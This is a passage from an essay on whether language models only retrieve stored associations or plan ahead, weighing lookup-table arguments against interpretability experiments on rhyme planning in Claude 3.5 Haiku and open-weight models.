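(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't matter to Block, who needs the machine to be only logically possible. It matters for a claim about Haiku, because a model with billions of weights cannot contain such a table. The sceptic must therefore mean many small tables, chained and combined, and Block's verdict on one enormous table does not automatically carry over to those.

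McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even an enormous lookup table must lack mental states. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table of all its responses, and McDermott argues that we should grant the table any mental states we granted the original program. One could object that the thinking happened while the procedure was filling in the table. Either way, the finished table would contain no intermediate steps, whereas the swaps revealed an intermediate step in Haiku.

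### The constant-time argument

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has made the best-known case that language models retrieve when they seem to plan. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls what they do universal approximate retrieval. A model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, rather than fetching an exact record as a database does.

The main evidence from Kambhampati's group comes from Blocks World, a standard test in which a program must work out how to restack a set of blocks. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that, without a worked example, giving the actions and objects misleading names cut the number of problems GPT-4 solved from 210 of 600 to one, and the number Claude 3 Opus solved from 356 to none. Such renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning programs.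 This is good evidence that those models relied on familiar wording in that task, but it doesn't show how a different model does a different task, such as picking a rhyme.

They also argue more generally that a system that takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. But in first-order logic, a procedure can eventually confirm any statement that follows from a given set of statements, while no procedure can recognise every statement that doesn't. A model that always answers after the same amount of computation therefore can't be working out the answer in every case.

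That is correct, but it doesn't apply to the Haiku cases. Some problems need only a limited number of steps. The adding circuit in a computer chip passes two numbers through a fixed arrangement of gates, takes the same time for every sum, and gives the right answer for every pair of numbers that fits in it. Adding 36 and 59 is a problem of this kind, so the fact that Haiku takes constant time doesn't show that it looks up the answer.

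The argument also applies only to a single pass. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out reasoning before answering, produced about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per logic puzzle in *ZebraLogic* (2025), compared with about 540 tokens for GPT-4o. On all but the hardest puzzles, o1-preview's count rose in proportion to the number of dead ends that an automatic solver hit. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes these tokens as carrying a computation's state from one pass to the next, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives the minimum number that some tasks require as their inputs grow. Kambhampati and colleagues respond in a footnote that step-by-step prompts or training essentially change the original prompt or training, so the argument covers little of what models do when they reason this way.

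*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives a different reason for doubt: even GPT-5.1 does its "reasoning" by completing text token by token. But as Beckmann and Queloz point out, we can infer little about how a model predicts tokens from the fact that it learned to predict them.

None of these writers argues that every arrow is a lookup and that every graph is therefore retrieval. That position is a reconstruction from their separate arguments. Block made no claim about language models. Geva and colleagues studied one type of layer and had doubts about extending their account to everything else. Kambhampati's two papers concern whole plans and predate the Haiku graphs.

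### What the claim has to rule out

The claim that language models only retrieve and look things up risks being trivially true. A table can represent any function on a finite set by listing each input beside its output. A language model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a table could in principle describe everything it does, as one could for a pocket calculator.

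A result about training makes a similar point from the inside. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, as a memory of its training data. In the simplest case, the layer's output for a new input x is

W·x = W₀·x + Σ eₜ (xₜ · x),

where W₀ holds the weights before training, each xₜ is an input from training and eₜ is the correction the layer received for it. The training inputs act as keys and the corrections as values. This is true whatever the layer has learned, so it can't distinguish a layer that memorised its examples from one that found a rule.

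The sceptic's claim is falsifiable only if it limits the size of the lookup tables, how they combine, or which inputs they cover. It clearly needs to limit how they combine, because otherwise every calculation a computer performs would count as lookup. Computer chips consist of logic gates, and a gate with two inputs is a table with four rows.

Two-digit addition illustrates the limits. A full table of sums needs 10,000 entries, because there are 100 × 100 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, each recording a fact such as that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The system also needs a rough estimate of the total, but narrowing it to ten consecutive numbers is enough, because exactly one of them ends in 5.

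The estimate has to be more precise than the tens digits alone allow. The tens digits of 36 and 59 only put the sum between 80 and 98, which leaves two sums ending in 5, 85 and 95. If the system instead places each number within a range of five, 35 to 39 and 55 to 59, the sum must lie between 90 and 98, and only 95 fits. There are 20 such ranges below 100, so a table of estimates would need 20 × 20 = 400 entries.

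Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines someone who can't add but has a book of instructions for summing twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries and could not exist. A much shorter book could give a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and a few procedures for carrying. Levesque claims that a person using the full table is only looking up answers, while one following the short book "is literally adding".

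| Method | Entries for two-digit sums | Extension to three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 10,000 | 1,000,000 entries |
| Last-digit table plus table of estimates | 100 + 400 | 100 + 40,000 entries |
| Single-digit table plus carrying | 100 | The same 100 entries |

Combining a last digit with an estimate therefore needs far less storage than a full table, but it isn't a general procedure for adding, because with ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be right to within about ten. Size alone doesn't rule out a full table in Haiku, since 10,000 entries would fit easily in a model with billions of weights. To find out which method Haiku uses, researchers have to look at what its features respond to and test it on sums it is unlikely to have seen.

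### Would human inference survive the same reduction?

Someone adding 36 and 59 on paper recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and recalls another sum. A doctor who suspects a disease recalls its other signs. If retrieval at each step rules out inference, these people are not inferring either. A sceptic could accept that, but could then no longer use a comparison with human inference against the model.

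The sceptic would do better to say what people add to retrieval. Kambhampati holds that finding a shortcut to an answer counts as reasoning only if the reasoner can also establish from first principles that the answer is correct. He admits that the difference is hard to detect in people. A job candidate who explains why manhole covers are round may have worked it out or studied a list of interview questions.

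Block says that if people turned out to work like his machine, he might have to call the machine intelligent, but that the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against people working that way. This is convincing as an argument against people searching through recorded conversations, but much less so against their combining large numbers of small associations, which could well be part of how they think.

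Block also reports William Lycan's objection to another of Block's examples, a body run by an army of tiny people. Lycan asks us to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's brain. We would see molecules bouncing about and might conclude, wrongly, that nothing there could amount to an experience. Block grants that this changes people's intuitions, though he thinks he can avoid the objection by having one person do all the work. The reductive argument seems open to the same objection, because anyone making it examines a graph one arrow at a time and concludes that the whole contains nothing more.

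### Lookups within a larger arrangement

An intermediate reading is that each step may be a lookup while the whole does something that no lookup does. Levesque's short book is the clearest example. Finding 15 where row 6 meets column 9 is a lookup, but the carrying procedures determine which digits to look up, in what order, and what to do with the results. Similarly, the features for "rabbit" could lead to each of the words before it by association and still have a role tied to a goal in the line.

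How the arrangement represents its inputs affects how much it has to store. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, observe that a separate concept for every combination of a word and a grammatical position would require a hopelessly large number of concepts. They propose instead that a network represents a sentence by binding each word, or filler, to its role and adding up the results:

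h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for a role such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. This gives "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" different representations. The test sentences used 77 occupations and five verbs, so 82 words and three roles allow over 29,000 combinations.

In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, Zhang and McCoy replaced the real internal state with one built from this formula, and the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For three large language models, the formula captured over 60% of the variation in the internal state, so it may miss a good deal. The results make it more plausible that large models combine reusable parts, but they don't show that Haiku does so when it plans or adds.

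The intermediate reading seems the most reasonable of the three, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The Dallas graph is an arrangement of lookups too, and a simple one. To show that planning, diagnosis or addition is richer, a defender has to identify something the arrangement does that two chained tables do not. The evidence bears on five points:

- Whether a represented outcome shapes earlier steps. If replacing the planned rhyme also changes the words before it to suit, the sceptic needs tables keyed to both the planned word and the line so far, and these quickly become very large.

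- Whether the model weighs evidence. A table of diagnoses keyed to ten yes-or-no findings needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, whereas a system that weighs the findings could make do with ten weights for each disease. Its leading diagnosis should shift by degrees as findings change, with strong evidence counting for more than weak, even in combinations it is unlikely to have met.

- Whether a procedure extends to new inputs. Two-digit sums are a poor test, because the training text probably contained most of them. Longer numbers are better.

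- Whether the model reuses its parts. If it stores separate tables for separate tasks, suppressing a feature in one should leave the other intact. If the tasks share a feature, both should suffer.

- Whether the tools can show any of this. The units of an attribution graph have keys and values by design, so the graph will resemble a network of lookups however the model works. The labels can mislead in the other direction, since a stored association looks much more like a plan once a researcher has named it "planned word".

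## Whether a planned rhyme shapes the line before it

A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could continue sensibly from the first line and, only at the final word, look for one that rhymes and makes sense. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation. A model that plans chooses the rhyme in advance and picks each word so that the line can end with it. Both methods could produce the same couplet, so the text alone doesn't show which one the model used.

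Anthropic says the researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, but concluded that it did. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as planning.

### Two conditions for planning

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Suppose a model has read n tokens and has an internal representation of some word or concept t.

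- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k > 1.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning earlier words that prepare for it.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". By the time the model reaches "Texas", it may already have a representation of Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model could predict the "is" in between without knowing the name of the capital. Backward planning would require the Austin representation to cause the model to write "is".

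Both conditions are causal, but much of the earlier work on planning in language models tested whether a probe could read a future word from the model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe would do very well on a model that always outputs the same word, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though neither task requires planning.

Hanna and Ameisen used short children's stories to test whether information that a probe can read also controls what the model writes. They gave several models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. On Llama-3-8B it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led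 to a different animal. If the information there controlled the choice, the animal should have changed to match, but it did in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched. The choice may have depended partly on other tokens, which the patch left alone. Even so, there was little sign that the models chose the words before the animal to prepare for it. One story introduced a "small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

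*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for couplets. It separates positions where a probe reads the coming rhyme unusually well from positions where patching in activity from another poem redirects the rhyme. Even the second kind of position is evidence only of forward planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) adds a requirement for backward planning to succeed, which is that the intermediate words must make the planned word more likely. One way to write this is

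P(t | x, c′) > P(t | x, c),

where x is the first line of the couplet, c′ is what the model writes next when it has the plan, and c is what it would have written otherwise. This rules out a plan that merely disturbs the line without leading up to its last word.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most probable token at each step.

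Lindsey and colleagues first built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit". An important part of the graph was on the line break, before the second line began, though they had expected rhyme and meaning features to combine at the end of the line. Features active on the "it" of "grab it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which in turn activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then feed "say rabbit" features on the last token before the rhyme, which raise the probability of "rabbit". The full graph also has features for earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

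That path suggests forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers built a second graph for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the line break activate a group of comparison features, which respond just before phrases such as "like a" and promote "like". The connection makes sense because a comparison lets a line about a man's hunger end in "rabbit".

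### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues then tested these graphs by steering Haiku itself. In the first experiments, they kept the second line fixed and measured the probability of its last word. Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme features at the line break, or adding different ones, strongly affected that probability.

They then intervened at each token in turn, subtracting the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature found in another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If adding "green" had just made the model more likely to mention the colour, adding it at other tokens should have had some effect too. The later computation therefore seems to get the ending from the line break.

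In the next experiments, the model rewrote the whole line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line's ending from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The simile also disappeared, which fits the new ending because hunger can be a habit without any "like". With "green" injected, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Apparently nothing later in the line was strong enough to restore the rhyme once the ending had changed.

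Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 lines out of 50 if both words went into every poem. Their examples of successes ended like this:

| Subject of the first line | End of Haiku's own second line | End with "rabbit" injected | End with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
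| Moonlight | "the peaceful night" | "a lone white rabbit" | "the meadow's verdant green" |
| Clouds and rain | "enchanting us all" | "like a timid hare" | "wet and green" |
| Boxes of books | "a bibliophile's might" | "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" | "vibrant and green" |
| A bot named Claude | "never flawed" | "loved to chat like a rabbit" | "tried to be helpful and green" |

The 70% figure is evidence of forward planning because it measures how the lines ended, not whether their earlier words led up to those endings. Some of the examples do lead up to the ending, as when a meadow precedes "green" or pages hop and bounce before "rabbit", but little about a helpful bot leads up to "green". One line ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

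Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, in which case Haiku plans more often than they detected, or that Haiku may improvise some of its rhymes instead of planning them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) returned to the same couplet with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description at the line break suggested a plan to end with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model by the difference between the activations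 produced from the two versions. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Their example of a success, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", differs from the original only in its last two words. The experiment supports forward planning but adds little to the evidence that the plan shapes the rest of the line.

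### Two lookups or a goal

A sceptic can describe the whole case with two tables. One pairs a sound with words that end in it, and the other pairs a word with phrases that often come before it:

rhyme: "-it" → rabbit, habit, …

lead-in: rabbit → "like a", green → "and", …

Chaining them gives

lead-in(rhyme("-it")) = lead-in(rabbit) = "like a".

This two-step lookup has the same form as the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It also explains the injections, which replace the first table's output before the second table uses it. On this view, the line break is only where the model stores a retrieved word until the second lookup.

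The injected lines give this reading some support. Three of the four "rabbit" lines in the table use "like a", as the original couplet did, and three of the four "green" lines end in "and green". These lines are a few published successes and not a fair sample, but a short list of stock phrases would explain how most of them reach their last word.

It is also not unusual for a model to settle on an answer early. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the same pattern for rhyme and factual recall in small open models. The model commits at an early layer, certain attention heads carry the commitment to the output, and no later layer corrects it. The two tasks used different heads, but if models settle on facts this way too, early commitment can't be what makes a rhyme a plan. The result is less informative about backward planning, because steering worked at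 the last token before the rhyme but had no effect at the line break, so there were no words left for a plan to shape.

A defender of the richer reading can reply that the rhyme case differs from the Dallas case in the order of events. The Texas features respond to a city already in the prompt and affect the answer that comes next. The "rabbit" features represent a word the model has not yet written, and they help select "like", which comes before it. Suppressing the "rabbit" features makes the model write a different line leading to a different ending, whereas suppressing the Texas features changes only the answer to the sentence about Dallas.

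The sceptic's second table already allows for this, since it goes from a word to what comes before it. Training could well produce such associations, because they help to predict text. The difficulty is that the right words depend on the rest of the poem as well as on the ending. "Hop and bounce" suits a rabbit, while "pages" suits boxes of books, and the line needs both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can end a line with any of 1,000 words in a poem on any of 1,000 subjects. A table with one lead-in for each combination needs

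1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries.

A model that stores associations for each ending and each subject separately, and lets both influence the next word, needs only 2,000 associations to cover 1,000 endings and 1,000 subjects. Attribution graphs suggest something like this arrangement, since every feature adds up the influences that reach it.

One of those influences comes from the planned rhyme word and affects the words that lead up to it. That role is linked to a goal, even if the sceptic is right to call each influence a lookup. On this couplet, Haiku seems to meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The evidence for the first is stronger, because it comes from the 25 poems as well as the couplet. A good test of the second would be to remove the last word from a steered line and check whether the remaining words make the injected ending more likely. Hanna and Ameisen ran this comparison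 on open models, with mostly negative results.

### An ordinary feature used as a goal

The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. In the models Hanna and Ameisen studied, the planning features also seemed to represent a word wherever it appeared, not only during planning. So researchers have not found a special kind of feature that marks a word as a goal. A sceptic might conclude that "planned word" is only a label attached to an ordinary feature.

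Philosophers would distinguish here between the content of a mental state, which is what it is about, and the attitude, which is how someone stands towards that content. One person believes that it will rain, another hopes so, and a third supposes it for the sake of argument. These states have the same content but lead to different behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that explaining an AI system requires both. It matters a great deal whether a system that represents a war believes that the war has happened or has it as a goal. He observes that the methods researchers use to find features reveal concepts better than whole propositions, and that it isn't obvious whether they reveal attitudes such as goals at all.

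A "rabbit" feature by itself represents only a concept, but on the line break of a couplet it seems to mean something like "the next line ends in 'rabbit'". If anything makes this a goal, it is how the model uses it. Chalmers describes a rough principle on which a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. The words Haiku writes after the line break lead to "rabbit", and when researchers change the feature, the words lead to a different ending. The experiment with different positions supports this view, because the same "green" feature set the ending at the line break and had no effect at the other tokens.

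So the model's use of an ordinary feature is only weak evidence against a plan. A person who wants rain and a person who expects it use the same concept of rain. The Texas features are ordinary too, but in the Dallas prompt the model uses them to represent the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

Chalmers is willing to say that even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, as long as the word doesn't imply a mind. Intentions require more. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several roles of an intention, following the philosopher Michael Bratman. An intention poses a problem that the agent has to solve, limits which other intentions the agent can adopt, and leads the agent to track its success. The planned rhyme fits the first role quite well, since the line has to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit and the simile is a way of doing that. It fits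 the second poorly, because the "habit" features are active on the same line break even though the line can't end in both "rabbit" and "habit". At that point the model seems to have candidate words but not yet a commitment to one.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, also draw on Bratman, but they turn his account into three testable properties. A goal must exist before the action, allow different ways of achieving it, and last while the action is under way. In a model that writes code, they found a representation of the next subtask, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they moved this representation from a Python program to a C++ one, the model usually began the same subtask in the new language. The "rabbit" feature also has the first two properties, since it is active before the line begins and different poems reach the word in different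 ways.

The third property is harder to apply, because the "rabbit" features are active only on the line break. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that their coding model doesn't carry its goal forward from token to token either, but frequently rereads the goal from the instructions, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains. Haiku may similarly attend to the line break as it writes. But "rabbit" doesn't appear in the couplet's first line, so Haiku would have to use the result of its own earlier computation, whereas the coding model could find its goal in the prompt.

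Finally, the features might represent a forecast that the line will end in "rabbit" rather than a goal. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the model does more than predict its own output: it considers several alternatives, and pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. The first reason is weak, because a forecast can also cover several outcomes. The second is better, because changing a forecast doesn't change the outcome it predicts.

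A harder test would be to insert a few words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending and let the model continue. If the features were only a forecast, the model should switch to an ending that fits the new words, whereas if they represented a goal, it should look for another way to end on "rabbit". Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of persistence in coding tasks and found that models of the size they studied did not show it reliably.

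## Whether other models plan their rhymes

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody outside the company can repeat the carrot experiments on it. Other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models, mostly Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. One group concluded that planning is universal, another that the model it studied improvised, and two more reached conclusions in between. But their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do. The groups changed different things inside the models and defined a plan differently.

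### The same couplet in a smaller model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. They used an instruction-tuned version, meaning one trained further to follow requests. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

To find out whether the model had planned "habit", they set two criteria for a feature that is active before the word appears:

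- Future-token encoding: the feature promotes the later word. The researchers multiply the feature's output direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores, and check whether the word is among the highest.
- Precursor influence: the feature affects the route to that word. The researchers subtract the feature's direction at the early position and let the model write on. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and the later word has to change too, and the later word has to disappear.

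A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If it promotes the word but has an effect only immediately before the word appears, it counts as improvisation.

No circuit for any part of Gemma's line met both criteria. Nainani and colleagues then inspected the circuit behind "habit", which had about 26,000 features. Some responded to sounds such as "et", and others to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last position. Apparently the model reached the end of its line and then selected a word that rhymes with "grab it" and fits the theme of compulsion. A lookup table keyed to sound and theme would describe that well. On this evidence, "habit" has no goal-linked role, because no representation of it has any effect until the model is about to write it.

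This is only one couplet, though, and even in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The encoding criterion also tests for a particular word. A feature at the line break that stood for the sound "-abit" and promoted a range of word fragments containing it might not count as encoding "habit", even if it strongly shaped the line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) studied the base version of the same model, which has had no instruction tuning, using a method that doesn't depend on features. The experiment used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin copied all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other and had the model write the fourth line. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 attempts,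 compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying, a difference that could be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 1.4%. The activations at the line break did differ between the paired poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme, but the model made almost no use of it six or so words later.

Steering at the line break almost always changed the first word of the next line instead of its rhyme. When Jacopin added a feature for "around", the word began the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, as in "Around the town, she went about", which still ends in the poem's own rhyme. Lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but all 38 contained "around" itself. Among lines without the word, the number fell from 17 to zero.

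Jacopin chose these features by the words they promote, so they may represent something like "say this next", which would make them a poor test of a plan. The patching experiment doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only one model. Jacopin describes a plan at the line break as "not recovered" in small models and does not claim to have ruled one out.

### Steering towards a different sound

Maar and colleagues, in *What's the plan?*, looked for plans to use a sound instead of a word. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. For each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", they collected 105 first lines written by another model. They averaged the activations at one position over 85 lines from each family, and used the difference between two averages as a steering vector:

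s = 1.5 × (mean for the new family − mean for the original family).

They then gave the model a new first line from the original family, added s at that same position in one layer, and let it write the second line. The position was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, whichever worked better.

For example, Gemma2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "night" rhyme family, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, steered lines ended on the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended on the original one. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were poor at rhyming even without steering.

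Jacopin objects that multiplying the difference vector by 1.5 doesn't steer every model equally strongly. The vector's length was 4.0 in a Llama model with one billion weights and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. These lengths are hard to interpret because the activations researchers add the vector to also differ in size between models. The objection is still a good reason not to rank model families by how well steering works, but it doesn't contradict the finding that steering changes the rhyme within each model.

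Maar and colleagues also examined whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. In their regeneration test, they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. For example, they checked whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that it came from a poem, would still produce "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick" from the removed first line. In all 23 models, words from the line's own rhyme family appeared more often than words from other families. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme family also led back to that family about as often as ordinary lines led back to theirs. Maar and colleagues therefore call planning a universal mechanism.

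For ordinary lines, the test confounds planning with subject matter. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, so the second line may be too, and a line about stars is likely to end in "bright" or "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines belonged to a different rhyme family. But a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" might still carry some of their subject matter along with their sound.

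### A changed cue or a changed plan

Maar and colleagues reason that if changing an early position predictably changes the later rhyme, that position must hold a representation of a plan. That doesn't follow when the position is the last word of the first line, because the next line has to rhyme with that word.

Steering the activations at the end of the first line can change the rhyme even in a model that never plans. Such a model could write the second line word by word and attend back to the first line's last word, "wing", only when it needs a rhyme. If a researcher makes the activations at "wing" resemble those at "night", the model will write "light" because its cue has changed. Steering at the line break is a more informative test of planning, since a line break has no sound of its own. When Maar and colleagues steered there, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

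*Where's the Plan?*, by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, focuses on this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first token of the new line. As a control, they ran the same kind of probe on general text, where it predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. So large models carry information about the rhyme at the line break.

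They then tested whether the models use it. They took two versions of a prompt, one with "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the other with "fear" as the last word, and patched activations from the second into the first. In a successful case the model continued "and hoped that someone would appear". They did this for five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts each. When they patched every layer at once, these shares of the lines took the other prompt's rhyme:

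| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

All the models except Gemma-3-27B seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it. They also represent the rhyme at the line break, but don't rely on that representation. "Fright" is then a cue in the prompt for retrieving something, much as "Dallas" is.

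In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the last word works well until about layer 30 of 62. It then quickly stops working, while patching at the line break begins to work, reaching its highest rate, 0.63, at layer 33. That rate is quite uncertain (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78) because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but a separate steering experiment with many more prompts showed the same shift from the last word to the line break, with success rates of 0.85 to 0.95.

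Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the last word. To isolate the heads' effect, Ma and Rui changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of the lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Random sets of heads had no effect.

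This removes the simplest form of the cue objection for Gemma-3-27B, but not a weaker form. The five heads copy information about the last word into the line break, and copying this cue does not show that the model plans a rhyme. The model might store the sound of "fright" there without using it until the end of the line. Ma and Rui themselves ask whether the model normally uses the information at the line break, or whether that information matters only when researchers insert it.

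When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the line break in Gemma3 27B, the model could still rhyme and its lines still led up to the rhyme, though a little less well. The same was true when they blocked attention to the last word instead. Only blocking both caused a serious failure. So the model probably uses the line break normally, but it can manage without it.

The other observation is that a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme. It is not active on the line break after the second line, although both lines end in the same sound. This suggests that the model stores the sound when another line has to rhyme with it, since simply copying the last sound into every line break should activate the feature on both. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show this pattern, which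 fits with the failure of line-break steering in Llama.

### A sound or a particular word

In Haiku, the features at the line break stood for "rabbit" and "habit", which are hard to explain as copied cues because neither word appears in the first line. Most of the work on open models tests only for a rhyme family, which is much less specific than a word. A model that represents only the sound of "night" as its line ending can delay selecting "light", "bright" or "sight" until it reaches the last word.

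Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards a particular word. After the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", they steered at the line break towards either "night" or "light". Both rhyme with "tight", so a change of rhyme sound could not explain a change of word. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families could have. They suggest that planning for specific words may appear only as models get larger.

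The result in Gemma3 27B is some of the better evidence that an open model can hold a word for the end of a line. It isn't conclusive, because the vectors came from a handful of first lines chosen to suggest "night" or "light" very strongly. The vectors might therefore push the model towards the subject of darkness, and the word could follow from that.

This difference also explains part of the conflict with the study of the carrot couplet. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote the word "habit", whereas Maar and colleagues looked for any shift towards a sound. A model that represents a sound in advance but selects the word late would fail the first test and pass the second.

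A sound can play a goal-linked role if it shapes the words before the rhyme. Similarly, someone could plan to end a speech on a joke, and build up to it, without knowing which joke. But a sound gives the model less to build towards than a specific word does. "Like a" can prepare for "rabbit", but hardly any phrase can prepare for every word that rhymes with "night".

### Two tests of whether the line leads up to the rhyme

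Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds little evidence that Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights plan their rhymes. A larger Qwen model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each of the smaller models continued them. The 14-billion model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

The attribution graphs for successful rhymes showed little planning. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line and bring over features for the "-ayed" sound, which then promoted "laid".

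Interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for an approaching line end near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before. A lookup triggered by the approaching end of the line would behave like this. The rhyme sound does affect which words the model writes, but only late in the line, when few words remain.

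Hanna and Ameisen then steered the rhyme itself by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and adding features for the rhyme sound of another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but it is open to the cue objection, because the features they changed represent the sound that ends the first line.

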